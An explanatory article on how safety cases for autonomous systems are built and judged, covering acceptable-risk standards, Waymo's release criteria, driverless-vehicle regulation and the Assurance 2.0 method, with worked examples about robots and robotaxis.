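# Safety cases for autonomous systems: how the arguments are built and whether virtual testing plus a million miles is enough evidence

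## What is a safety case, and why do autonomous systems need one?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases, as do suppliers of military equipment. In several of these industries, the operator cannot start work until a regulator accepts the case. Newer standards for self-driving vehicles also require one. The wider term "assurance case" covers the same kind of argument about any critical property, such as security.

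The British Ministry of Defence defines a safety case in its standard Def Stan 00-56. The ministry's online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), repeats the definition, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument that the system is safe when people use it for a stated purpose in stated surroundings. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, by Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), then at the British consultancy Adelard, defines a safety case as a documented body of evidence that provides a convincing argument. The newer definition rightly puts the argument before the evidence, because test reports do not make a safety case until someone explains why they justify the conclusion.

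Both definitions limit a safety case to one use and one environment. A case for a shuttle on a fixed route at 20 km/h does not cover the same shuttle on a motorway. In the ministry's guidance, the safety case is all the safety information and arguments gathered over a project's life, and the safety case report summarises them at a particular milestone.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence is the factual material used to support it, such as test results, analyses, design documents and records of past service. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out in a set of argument templates for autonomous systems that a top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to confirm or refute. The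 developer therefore keeps breaking it into lower claims until each is specific enough to check directly against evidence.

Take an invented delivery robot that drives along the footpaths of a university campus at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. One part of its safety case might look like this:

- Top claim: the robot stops before it touches a person in its path.
- Detection claim: the robot detects every person in its path at a distance of 3 m or more. The evidence is a set of trials with people of different heights and clothing, in different light.
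- Braking claim: once it has detected a person, the robot comes to rest within 1.35 m. The evidence is a set of brake tests and a calculation. The robot takes 0.4 s to react, in which it rolls 0.6 m, and then slows at 1.5 m/s², which takes another 0.75 m.

The argument holds only for a person who stands still. In that case, the robot needs 1.35 m to stop, which is well short of 3 m. Someone walking towards the robot at the same 1.5 m/s covers 2.1 m in the 1.4 s that the robot needs to stop, and 2.1 m plus 1.35 m is more than 3 m. A child who steps out from behind a hedge one metre ahead is already too close for the robot to stop in time. The top claim can therefore be false even when both lower claims are true and the evidence for each is flawless.

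The step from the lower claims to the higher one failed. A careful developer writes a side claim for every such step to explain why the lower claims are enough, and a reviewer can then challenge it. The approaching walker is a defeater, a recorded reason to doubt some part of the case, which the developer must answer or accept as remaining risk. A lower speed would help here, because at 1 m/s the robot and the walker together cover about 2.3 m before the robot stops. For the hedge, the developer needs a different solution, perhaps a rule that keeps the robot off paths with hiding places.

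Even a repaired argument does not prove conclusively that a system is safe. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls such arguments inductive, meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion but do not guarantee it, because nobody can test every situation or know everything about the system's surroundings. He also notes that engineers have no generally accepted way to measure the strength of an inductive argument, so the assessment depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement.

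Real safety cases contain hundreds of claims, and engineers usually draw them as diagrams. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by Adelard, links each claim to its support through an explicit argument node and relies heavily on written justification. Its users build arguments from five standard building blocks. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, shows claims as goals and reasoning as strategies, and relies more on the diagram to convey the structure. Rushby finds the two notations similar, differing mainly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows.

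### From fixed rules to arguments

Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents, mostly in Britain. According to Rushby, the nuclear industry began writing them after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation made them a requirement in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive that required written safety reports from hazardous plants. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases only after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 men died. Hudson's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* describes the 1992 regulations that followed,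 which made it an offence to operate an installation without an approved safety case after November 1995. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* imposed a similar condition on whoever controls railway infrastructure. In defence, the 1997 version of Def Stan 00-55 was the first standard to explicitly require a safety case for software, according to *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010).

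The older approach is to show conformance to a prescriptive standard, which states what the builder or operator must do. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, gives two British examples. Under regulations from 1965, once a power press's tools had been set, nobody could use it until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. An inspector can check whether this was done and answer yes or no. The Factories Act 1961 instead required that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left the owner to work out which parts were dangerous and what fencing would be adequate. A safety case takes this second approach much further. The operator identifies the dangers, chooses the controls and the evidence, and defends those choices before a regulator who can reject them.

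Prescriptive rules have a decent record. Wilkinson reports that many people credited the power press rules, together with active enforcement, with a dramatic fall in accidents. But Bloomfield and Bishop observe that such rules are based on past experience, so they can fit a new kind of system badly and may even keep engineers from adopting better practice. The rules also blur responsibility, because if an operator follows them all and an accident still happens, people blame the rules rather than the operator.

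The guideline DO-178C sets out 71 objectives for the most critical software on commercial aircraft. Rushby, writing in 2015, knew of no serious aircraft incident that investigators had traced to faulty software rather than faulty requirements. Yet the guideline contains no explicit explanation of why meeting those objectives makes software safe. As long as each new aircraft resembles the last, the service record can substitute for that explanation. A developer with a new technology has no such record and must supply the explanation.

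Rushby acknowledges that this freedom has drawbacks. A whole industry scrutinises a shared guideline, but perhaps only the developer and one regulator will ever examine a custom-made argument. People also tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe. He would prefer developers to adapt templates that a community of experts has reviewed.

### What autonomy and machine learning change

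*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss, Cooke and colleagues, 2020) uses "autonomy" to mean a system's capability to behave without direct control by a human operator. Most such systems now depend on machine learning, in which a program acquires its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The usual form is a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that conventional functional safety standards, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles, did not address the characteristics of such software.

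Nobody can fully specify the inputs to an autonomous system. A conventional brake controller receives a pedal position and a few wheel speeds, and an engineer can write down the permitted range of each. The number of different images that a one-megapixel colour camera can in principle deliver has more than seven million digits, and no written rule picks out the ones that contain a pedestrian. Developers therefore restrict the system to an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to operate. For the campus robot, this might be named footpaths, in daylight, without ice. The restriction helps, but unexpected things can still turn up within it, such as a person in a carnival costume walking along a permitted path on a dry afternoon. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if circumstances are unfavourable, such as the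 robot moving at full speed with a dirty lens. The list of possible hazards is open-ended too, and engineers can analyse only the ones they have thought of.

Machine learning causes less of this difficulty than people often assume, according to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025). Any system that works in an open environment needs a careful definition of its inputs, even if programmers wrote it by hand. Learning adds a dependence on data, so the developer must also argue that the training and test examples are labelled correctly, occur in suitable proportions and cover the conditions the system will meet. Replacing the neural network would remove the argument about datasets, but the system would still have to work in an open environment.

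Machine learning also makes it hard to trace requirements to code. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, already called for tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests. A reviewer of a conventional program can find the lines that apply the brake when an obstacle is near and check them against the specification. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has no comparable lines, because its behaviour arises from many weights acting together, and no engineer chose any of them to satisfy a particular requirement. The requirement itself is often incomplete, since "detect every pedestrian" presupposes a definition of what a pedestrian looks like. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) concluded that some learning algorithms, for instance in vision, may be intrinsically unverifiable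 against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. It was more hopeful about other functions, such as planning.

In a car with driver assistance, the developer can argue that an attentive human will notice a mistake and take over, although the handover can itself fail. The developer of a driverless vehicle can't make that argument. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that either the AI components must never make errors, or a monitoring component must detect the errors and intervene before they end in catastrophe. Since no one can promise error-free AI components, much of the work goes into monitors. A monitor reduces how much the developer must trust the learned component, but the developer must then make a case for the monitor too. That case can't simply assume that the monitor will work whenever the learned component fails, because the same conditions, such as fog, can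 blind both.

Finally, the system keeps changing. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reviews earlier studies, which found that developers changed autonomous components significantly more often than other components and fixed more bugs in them per thousand lines of code. Retraining a network may change any of its weights, including those behind behaviour the developer did not mean to alter. Test results from last month's version are then, strictly speaking, results for a different system, and the developer needs a reason to think they still apply. The surroundings also change, as new road layouts and new kinds of vehicle appear. Topcu and colleagues conclude that assurance for autonomous systems is "not once and for all".

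Safety cases are not easy to write, but developers turn to them because existing standards were written for other kinds of software, and there is no long service record to show that a given set of checks is sufficient. In their 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues see a trend towards standards that specify the outcome and let developers choose how to achieve it, including UL 4600 for autonomous products and the British specification PAS 1881.

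Developers rely heavily on testing because they can learn so little from reading the code. In operational testing, they run the real system in its real environment, or one like it, and record failures. For example, they might test a robot on a campus or a car on public roads. In virtual testing, they simulate the environment, the system or both. A simulator can run a thousand cases of a child stepping out from behind a hedge in an afternoon without endangering anyone, but the results count as evidence only to the extent that the simulated children, hedges and cameras resemble real ones. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommended in 2020 that developers specify and justify the role of each kind of simulation and establish confidence in the simulator itself.

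Anyone who writes or judges a safety case for an autonomous system faces three questions. What must the developer show before the system can be called acceptably safe? How do separate arguments, each with gaps, combine into one that deserves confidence? And how much evidence is enough? For example, would a large programme of virtual tests and a million miles of real driving be sufficient?

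## What does "acceptably safe" mean, and how is it turned into objectives?

Nobody can test the claim that a driverless car is acceptably safe until someone decides how much risk is acceptable. Each of four competing standards compares the car's risk with something different: the cost of reducing it further, the average driver's record, a good driver's performance, or society's view of what is reasonable.

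### Standards of acceptable risk

Under British safety law, whoever creates a risk must reduce it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a heated cover to keep ice off a car's camera costs £400, and fitting covers to a fleet of 1,000 cars would prevent two serious injuries over the fleet's life. At £200,000 per injury, the developer would find it hard to justify leaving the covers out. It could much more easily justify refusing a £40 million redesign that prevented the same two injuries.

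Under ALARP, a developer must keep reducing risk while cheap improvements remain. But the standard doesn't require comparing the car with the drivers it replaces, so a developer could make every affordable improvement and still have a car that crashes more often than people do. British regulators add an upper limit to rule out the worst cases. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive suggested a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the risk of death that an activity imposes on a member of the public. That limit is too high to help much with cars. About 1,600 people a year die on British roads, or roughly 1 in 40,000, so traffic could become four times as deadly before it reached the limit.

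Other people compare the car with human drivers. They consider a driverless car acceptable if it causes no more harm than people cause on average over the same distance on similar roads or, more strictly, if it causes less. The main argument is that delay leads to more deaths, because people keep driving and crashing in the meantime. Kalra and Groves (2017), of the RAND Corporation, modelled this in *The Enemy of Good*, comparing allowing the cars on the road once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Over the long run, waiting did not save lives in any scenario they tried, and in some it led to many more deaths. The result depends on the assumption that the cars keep improving once they are in use.

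One objection is that the average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or reading their phones, so a system that only matches it would drive worse than most sober adults. A more serious objection is that a better average can hide new risks, or risks that fall on the wrong people. In a hypothetical city, 100 people a year die in traffic, 60 of them in cars and 40 on foot. Driverless cars cut the deaths inside cars to 30, but they have trouble recognising people after dark, and pedestrian deaths rise to 50. The total falls from 100 to 80, but pedestrians get none of the benefit and ten more of them die each year. The cars may also bring dangers that human drivers never posed, such as a software fault that stops a whole fleet on a motorway at once, and a good average would not reveal these.

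People who judge safety by the average can reply that 20 more people would die each year if the cars were kept off the road, and that most road policies shift some risk from one group to another. This argument is strong if the only choice is between these cars and none, but weaker if the developer could fix the night-time problem first.

A better reply is to keep the average and add conditions, such as separate limits for pedestrians and for severe crashes, and a review of individual events. The driverless taxi company Waymo does this. Its paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) warns that aggregate measures alone may miss some risks, such as poor performance in a single scenario. The extra conditions require more evidence. In the imaginary city, pedestrians originally made up 40 of every 100 deaths, so measuring the pedestrian rate as precisely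 as the overall rate would take two and a half times as many miles.

The public may want more than a good average. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) cites its own survey of 2,130 adults, in which 68 per cent wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary ones and 3 per cent wanted looser ones. The question was about standards rather than crash rates, so a developer can't use the answers to decide how much safer than a human the car should be.

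Regulators in Britain and at the United Nations have chosen a more demanding standard, that of a careful and competent driver, which excludes drunk and distracted drivers. It can also be applied to a single crash, because investigators can ask whether such a driver would have avoided it, much as a court would ask about a person. Waymo's engineers compare the company's software with a computer model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, testing both in the same dangerous situations.

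This standard is hard to apply because the driver is hypothetical. Consumer Reports told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria for judging it. Proposed guidance on the new UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves the method to manufacturers, who may compare the car with a reference driver or start from the behaviour they expect of a good one, and should explain how they did it. Two manufacturers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same car. Some failures may also have no human equivalent. A person can have a blown tyre, as Favarò and colleagues point out, but it is hard to say what the equivalent of a computer failure would be for a careful driver.

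Industry standards use a broader phrase, "absence of unreasonable risk". The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Waymo defends this definition by arguing that no activity is free of risk, so the public has to agree on a level it will accept. The phrase also covers harms that crash rates don't include, such as a stranger getting into the car. But the definition is close to circular, because it makes a risk unacceptable when society does not accept it. Without a public decision to cite, a developer has to guess what society would accept, and has an interest in the answer. In practice, someone usually has to define the phrase more specifically, using one of the comparisons with human drivers.

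### From a standard to a test target

A developer has to turn whichever standard it chooses into a set of acceptability objectives, the conditions that must hold before anyone accepts the remaining risk. One such objective is that the car puts pedestrians at no greater risk than human drivers do. An objective written in a form that someone can check, often with a threshold, is an acceptance criterion. ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, separates the criterion, which defines how safe the car must be, from the validation target, a value for how much evidence developers need to argue that they have met the criterion.

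Suppose a company plans to run 500 robotaxis, each driving 40,000 miles a year, and the city will tolerate at most ten injury crashes a year.

1. **Miles per year.** The fleet drives 500 × 40,000 = 20 million miles a year.
2. **Acceptance criterion.** Ten crashes in 20 million miles is 0.5 per million miles, or one every 2 million miles. The true crash rate must not be higher than this.
3. **Validation target.** Assume that crashes happen independently and at a constant rate *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then e^(−*rn*). The company wants a test that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing, so it sets e^(−*rn*) = 0.05. This gives *rn* ≈ 3.0 and *n* ≈ 6 million miles.

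The company must therefore drive about 6 million miles without an injury crash. If one crash occurs, the same level of confidence requires about 9.5 million miles in total. If the city wants to cut the chance of a lucky pass from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the crash-free distance rises to about 9.2 million miles, although the safety criterion stays the same.

If the city limits crashes per year, the permitted rate per mile depends on the size of the fleet. When the company doubles the fleet and the city still tolerates only ten crashes a year, the permitted rate halves and the crash-free test doubles to 12 million miles. If the city had agreed to a rate per mile instead, it would have to accept twenty crashes a year from the larger fleet.

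ISO 21448 allows acceptance criteria to be qualitative rather than statistical. A developer can also set criteria for the work itself, such as completing every planned hazard analysis.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo has published a detailed account of how it does this. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues began with the hazards, which they sorted into three layers:

- **Architectural hazards** are built into the vehicle and its computing platform. For example, the choice and placement of sensors may leave a blind spot.
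- **Behavioural hazards** come from the way the car drives, such as getting too close to other road users.
- **In-service operational hazards** come from running the service in a complicated world. Someone may secure cargo badly, or an intruder may get into the vehicle.

The layers overlap, and a problem in one layer can be fixed in another. If dirt tends to block a sensor, engineers can add a cleaning system, program the car to slow down when the sensor's view is obstructed, or have depot staff check the sensor before each shift.

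For behavioural hazards, Waymo describes each criterion along five dimensions. These are how severe the harm could be, whether the car started the conflict or responded to someone else, the ability under test (obeying the rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions), whether the car is working normally or in a degraded state, and whether the criterion applies to single events or overall rates. Engineers can then look for combinations that no criterion covers. Waymo's collision avoidance tests, for instance, cover only a fully working car that responds to other people's mistakes, so other criteria have to cover conflicts that the car starts and cars with a failed sensor. The method depends on a sufficiently complete list of hazards, which no developer of an autonomous system can guarantee.

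Two years later, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) listed the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each new release, but gave no numerical targets or benchmarks for any of them.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | What the paper leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed hazards from malfunctions, design shortcomings and foreseeable misuse, and verified the resulting safety requirements | The risk target for each cause of a hazard |
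| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit each weakness, and how much harm would follow | The boundary of "substantial" risk |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks, and how much risk the unverified ones leave | The numerical meaning of "very low" risk |
| Collision avoidance testing | How often and how severely the car would crash in conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver | The minimum score for each group of scenarios |
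| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with an adjusted human rate | The human rates and the required margin |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and strandings, especially near fast roads | The target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules in test scenarios and in driving | The passing scores and target rates |
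| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, using results from all the criteria | The targets for each context |
| High severity assessment | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up | The frequency cut-off, which the paper prints as "X%" |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with every relevant bug, judged by its worst plausible result | The rules for which bugs count |
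| Risk management | Risks from missing or inadequate requirements, and whether staff resolve serious ones on time | The time limits, and the collision rates that define "very low" |
| Field safety | Whether staff watch for new risks in service and act on them | The level of risk that leads to a suspension |

In the imaginary city, a company that applied the criterion for vulnerable road users would examine pedestrian collisions separately and could notice a rise from 40 to 50. How large a rise it would accept is one of the missing numbers. Without those numbers, an outsider can see what Waymo examines but can't tell how hard its tests are to pass. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and then on minimum values, and they refer readers to other Waymo papers for some of the company's methods of setting targets.

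Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results, and no criterion automatically outranks the others, so an outsider with all the numbers still could not predict the decision. Senior staff weigh the results together, which the paper calls a "qualitative aggregation of residual risk". One failed indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases. Some judgement is unavoidable because nobody knows how to add a cybersecurity weakness to a collision rate, but judgement also lets people explain away an inconvenient result.

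Waymo's governance limits that room to some extent. Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and reports on how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets, makes the final decision and is accountable for it. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them for a release that has just missed them.

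The board can also approve a release with restrictions. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow more miles in one city than in another. As in the arithmetic for the 500 robotaxis, a cap that halves the miles also halves the expected crashes if the crash rate stays the same.

A separate team writes the safety case and looks for weaknesses in the process, and another internal reviewer checks that team's work for bias. But all these people work for Waymo, which benefits when a launch goes ahead. Favarò and colleagues themselves say the twelve criteria are not sufficient without sound safety management.

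### The standards written into law

The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A system must pose no unreasonable safety risk and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

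The UN regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them objected, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157, already covers automated lane keeping and requires that the system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

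In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The Act sets no numerical threshold.

American federal law has no separate safety level for automated driving. For all vehicles, Congress defined motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents and of death or injury in them. Consumer Reports notes that NHTSA, the regulator, decides what is unreasonable mostly through its powers over defects and noncompliance. The UN forum also drafted a parallel text for countries such as the United States, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on it. Each country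 decides through its own process whether to adopt any of the text.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. On that wording alone, the city where pedestrian deaths rose from 40 to 50 would pass, because total deaths fell. The regulation remains in force, but the Commission amended it in 2026. According to the recitals on Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law, the changes required adapting several definitions, so this one may have changed. The current wording is in the consolidated text of 24 March 2026.

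In a footnote to the technical annex of the EU regulation, as adopted in 2022, the Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible acceptance criterion, but allows manufacturers to justify a different measure. That is one death in 10 million hours or, at an average of 30 mph, one in 300 million miles. By the same calculation as for the robotaxis, a developer would have to drive about 900 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars meet this criterion.

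## What are the building blocks of an argument, and when do they fit together?

A developer with an acceptance criterion needs an argument linking that criterion to test reports and other evidence. Any step of that argument can fail, as one did in the campus robot's case. To make the steps easier to write and check, Bloomfield and Netkachova (*Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, 2014) analysed the structure of real cases and derived five standard steps, or building blocks: concretion, decomposition, calculation, substitution and evidence incorporation.

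### From a vague claim to a test report

The developer of a hypothetical driverless taxi, which runs on city streets at up to 30 mph, wants to argue that the taxi detects pedestrians adequately. The argument below uses each building block once.

Concretion gives a vague claim a more precise meaning. Here the developer replaces "adequately" with a rate and a distance.

- Claim: the taxi detects pedestrians adequately.
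- Lower claim: the taxi misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians in its path, where a miss means that it has not detected the person by the time they are 30 m away.
- Side claim: a taxi that meets this target detects pedestrians well enough to satisfy the acceptance criterion for pedestrian injuries.

A taxi that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 22 m to stop from 30 mph, so the distance is reasonable. The typical mistake is to replace the vague claim with a precise but weaker one. For example, if 1 pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, the taxi could detect none of them and still meet the target.

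Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by component, hazard, period of time or driving condition.

- Claim: the taxi misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians.
- Lower claims: it misses at most 1 in 1,000 by day, and at most 1 in 1,000 by night.
- Side claim: day and night, as the engineers define them, cover all the conditions in which the taxi operates.

The usual mistake in splitting up a claim is to leave something out. Suppose the engineers define day as the hours when the sun is well above the horizon, and night as the hours after dark. Sunset, when low sun can shine straight into the camera, falls into neither period, so the taxi could fail to detect half the pedestrians then and the claims for day and night would both still be true. When a developer splits a claim by hazard, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires a side claim that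 the list includes every hazard and that the argument also covers combinations of hazards. For example, a taxi may cope with darkness or a dirty lens alone, but not with both at once.

Calculation works out the value in one claim from the values in other claims. The taxi has a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

- Claim: by night, the taxi misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians.
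- Lower claims: by night, the camera misses at most 2 in 100 and the lidar at most 5 in 100.
- Side claim: the taxi responds when either sensor detects someone, and a miss by one sensor does not make a miss by the other more likely.

The arithmetic, 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, is correct, but the side claim may be false, because dark clothing reflects little light back to either sensor. Suppose all the misses involve the 1 pedestrian in 10 who wears dark clothing. The camera then misses 20 per cent of these people and the lidar misses 50 per cent. Even if the misses are independent within this group, both sensors miss the same 10 per cent of it, which is 1 in 100 of all pedestrians and ten times the limit.

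Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent. Developers use it whenever they test a model, a prototype or an earlier version instead of the real system.

- Claim: on real streets at night, the camera misses at most 2 in 100 pedestrians.
- Lower claim: in 5,000 simulated encounters at night, the camera's software missed 60 pedestrians.
- Side claim: the simulated encounters are a fair sample of real ones and at least as difficult for the camera, and 5,000 of them are enough to rule out a rate above 2 in 100.

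Sixty misses in 5,000 is 1.2 in 100, which leaves some room for chance. The danger is that the developer treats the simulator as equivalent to the street without showing that it is. If the simulated headlights light up dark clothing better than real ones do, the same camera might miss 6 in 100 people on the street, and the developer couldn't tell from the 5,000 results.

Evidence incorporation connects the lowest claim to the evidence itself.

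- Claim: in 5,000 simulated encounters at night, the camera's software missed 60 pedestrians.
- Evidence: the test report.
- Side claim: the report includes every run, the engineers tested the version of the software that is in the taxi, and the program that scored the runs counted the misses correctly.

People often go wrong here by reading more into a report than it contains. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of an analyst who reads that a system passed a certain number of tests and concludes that it is reliable. This doesn't follow, because almost any system will eventually pass that many tests if failures along the way are ignored. The analyst also has to check that the passes were consecutive and that there were no other failures.

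For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend separating the "measured" claim, which describes what the evidence is, from the "useful" claim, which describes what it means. In the taxi argument, the count of 60 misses is the measured claim, and the camera's performance on real streets is the useful one. They illustrate the difference with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These counts came only from planes that had survived, so they showed where a plane could take damage and still get home. Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting the armour where the returning planes had fewer holes. Similarly, a taxi developer can't estimate the miss rate from the taxi's own list of detected pedestrians, because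 the people it missed are not on the list.

### When the blocks fit together

The blocks fit together when each step supports exactly the claim that the step above it uses. Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument logically valid if all its claims match this way and every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption. The taxi argument is not yet valid because the developer has followed one branch down to a test report but has offered nothing for the daytime claim, the lidar claim or any of the side claims.

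Software can check whether the claims match in wording. In the drawing tool that Bloomfield and Rushby helped to develop, the lower claim of one step and the upper claim of the next are the same box, so they cannot differ. People still have to judge whether the reasons given for a step support the claim in the box. If all the simulated pedestrians were adults, the test supports only a claim about adult pedestrians, even though the box refers to pedestrians in general. An argument is sound only if it is logically valid and people have good reason to accept every step.

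### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Bloomfield and Rushby use the five blocks in a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. Its main rule is that steps should be deductive wherever possible. In a deductive step, the upper claim must be true if the lower claims and the side claim are true. In an inductive step, the lower claims only make the upper claim more likely. Written as logic, a deductive step has this form:

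(side claim AND lower claim 1 AND lower claim 2 AND …) → upper claim

Logically, a side claim is another lower claim, and it needs its own evidence. Without its side claim, the day-and-night step would be inductive. Good results by day and by night would suggest good results overall, since most of the taxi's driving happens in one or the other, but readers would have to work out for themselves what might be missing. With the side claim, the developer has to assert that the definitions of day and night cover all of the taxi's driving, and a reviewer can ask whether they include sunset. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that every inductive step contains an unstated doubt, and that it is better to remove the doubt or at least state it.

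The method also moves specialist knowledge out of the argument and into separate documents, which Bloomfield and Rushby call theories. They take an example from a tutorial by Holloway, in which a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The argument rests on four claims: Tim meets the legal requirements, he has had no accidents, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life is currently making him drive worse. The father also needs a reason to believe that these are the right claims and that they are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby would have experts on young drivers give that reason in a theory, so the father's argument would only have to show that the theory is credible and applies to Tim. Similarly, the taxi developer could cite a reviewed theory of how to validate a camera simulator instead of inventing one in the safety case.

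Finally, developers must weigh evidence against the counterclaim, the claim that the opposite is true. It isn't enough that a good test result is likely if the camera is good. The result must also be unlikely if the camera is bad. One measure of this, published by Kemeny and Oppenheim in 1952, compares the probability of the evidence *E* if the claim *C* is true with its probability if *C* is false:

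[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

The value is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for worthless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the simulator contains mostly easy scenes, so that a good camera passes 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 60 per cent. A pass then scores 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. In a harder simulator, a good camera passes 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 5 per cent, so a pass scores 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88. A pass in the harder simulator is much better evidence, although a good camera is less likely to pass.

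The same reasoning favours varied evidence. After 5,000 successful encounters in one simulator, another 5,000 successes would be expected whether or not the simulator is realistic. A night test with dummies on a real track could still go badly if the simulator is unrealistic, so a good result there adds more. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually ask developers to put numbers on these probabilities, and think rough ratings such as low, medium and high are enough to expose weak evidence.

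### Defeaters

Assurance 2.0 requires developers to search for defeaters and to record these doubts and their answers, because people tend to look for confirmation. The term "defeater" comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. Suppose the taxi developer records 200 encounters with pedestrians on real streets at night, and the camera misses 12 of them, or 6 in 100. If the camera's true miss rate were 2 in 100, a result this bad would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such trials. The claim about the camera is therefore almost certainly false, and improving the simulator would not make it true.

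The claim above it, about the taxi's overall performance at night, may still be true. If the lidar misses 1 in 100 pedestrians rather than 5 in 100, and its misses are independent of the camera's, which misses 6 in 100, then both sensors miss the same pedestrian at a rate of 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000, which is within the limit. A false lower claim removes the support for the higher one without disproving it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) therefore marks the higher claim as "unsupported" rather than "false".

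An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that a claim is adequately supported. For example, an engineer might find that the simulated headlights light up dark clothing too brightly. The camera may still work very well on the street, but the 5,000 simulated encounters are no longer a good reason to think so. The developer must correct the simulator and repeat the test, or find other evidence.

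When someone attaches a doubt to a claim, even without proof, Bloomfield and colleagues treat that claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported until somebody resolves the doubt. If the engineers confirm the problem with the headlights, they have to change the argument, and perhaps the taxi as well.

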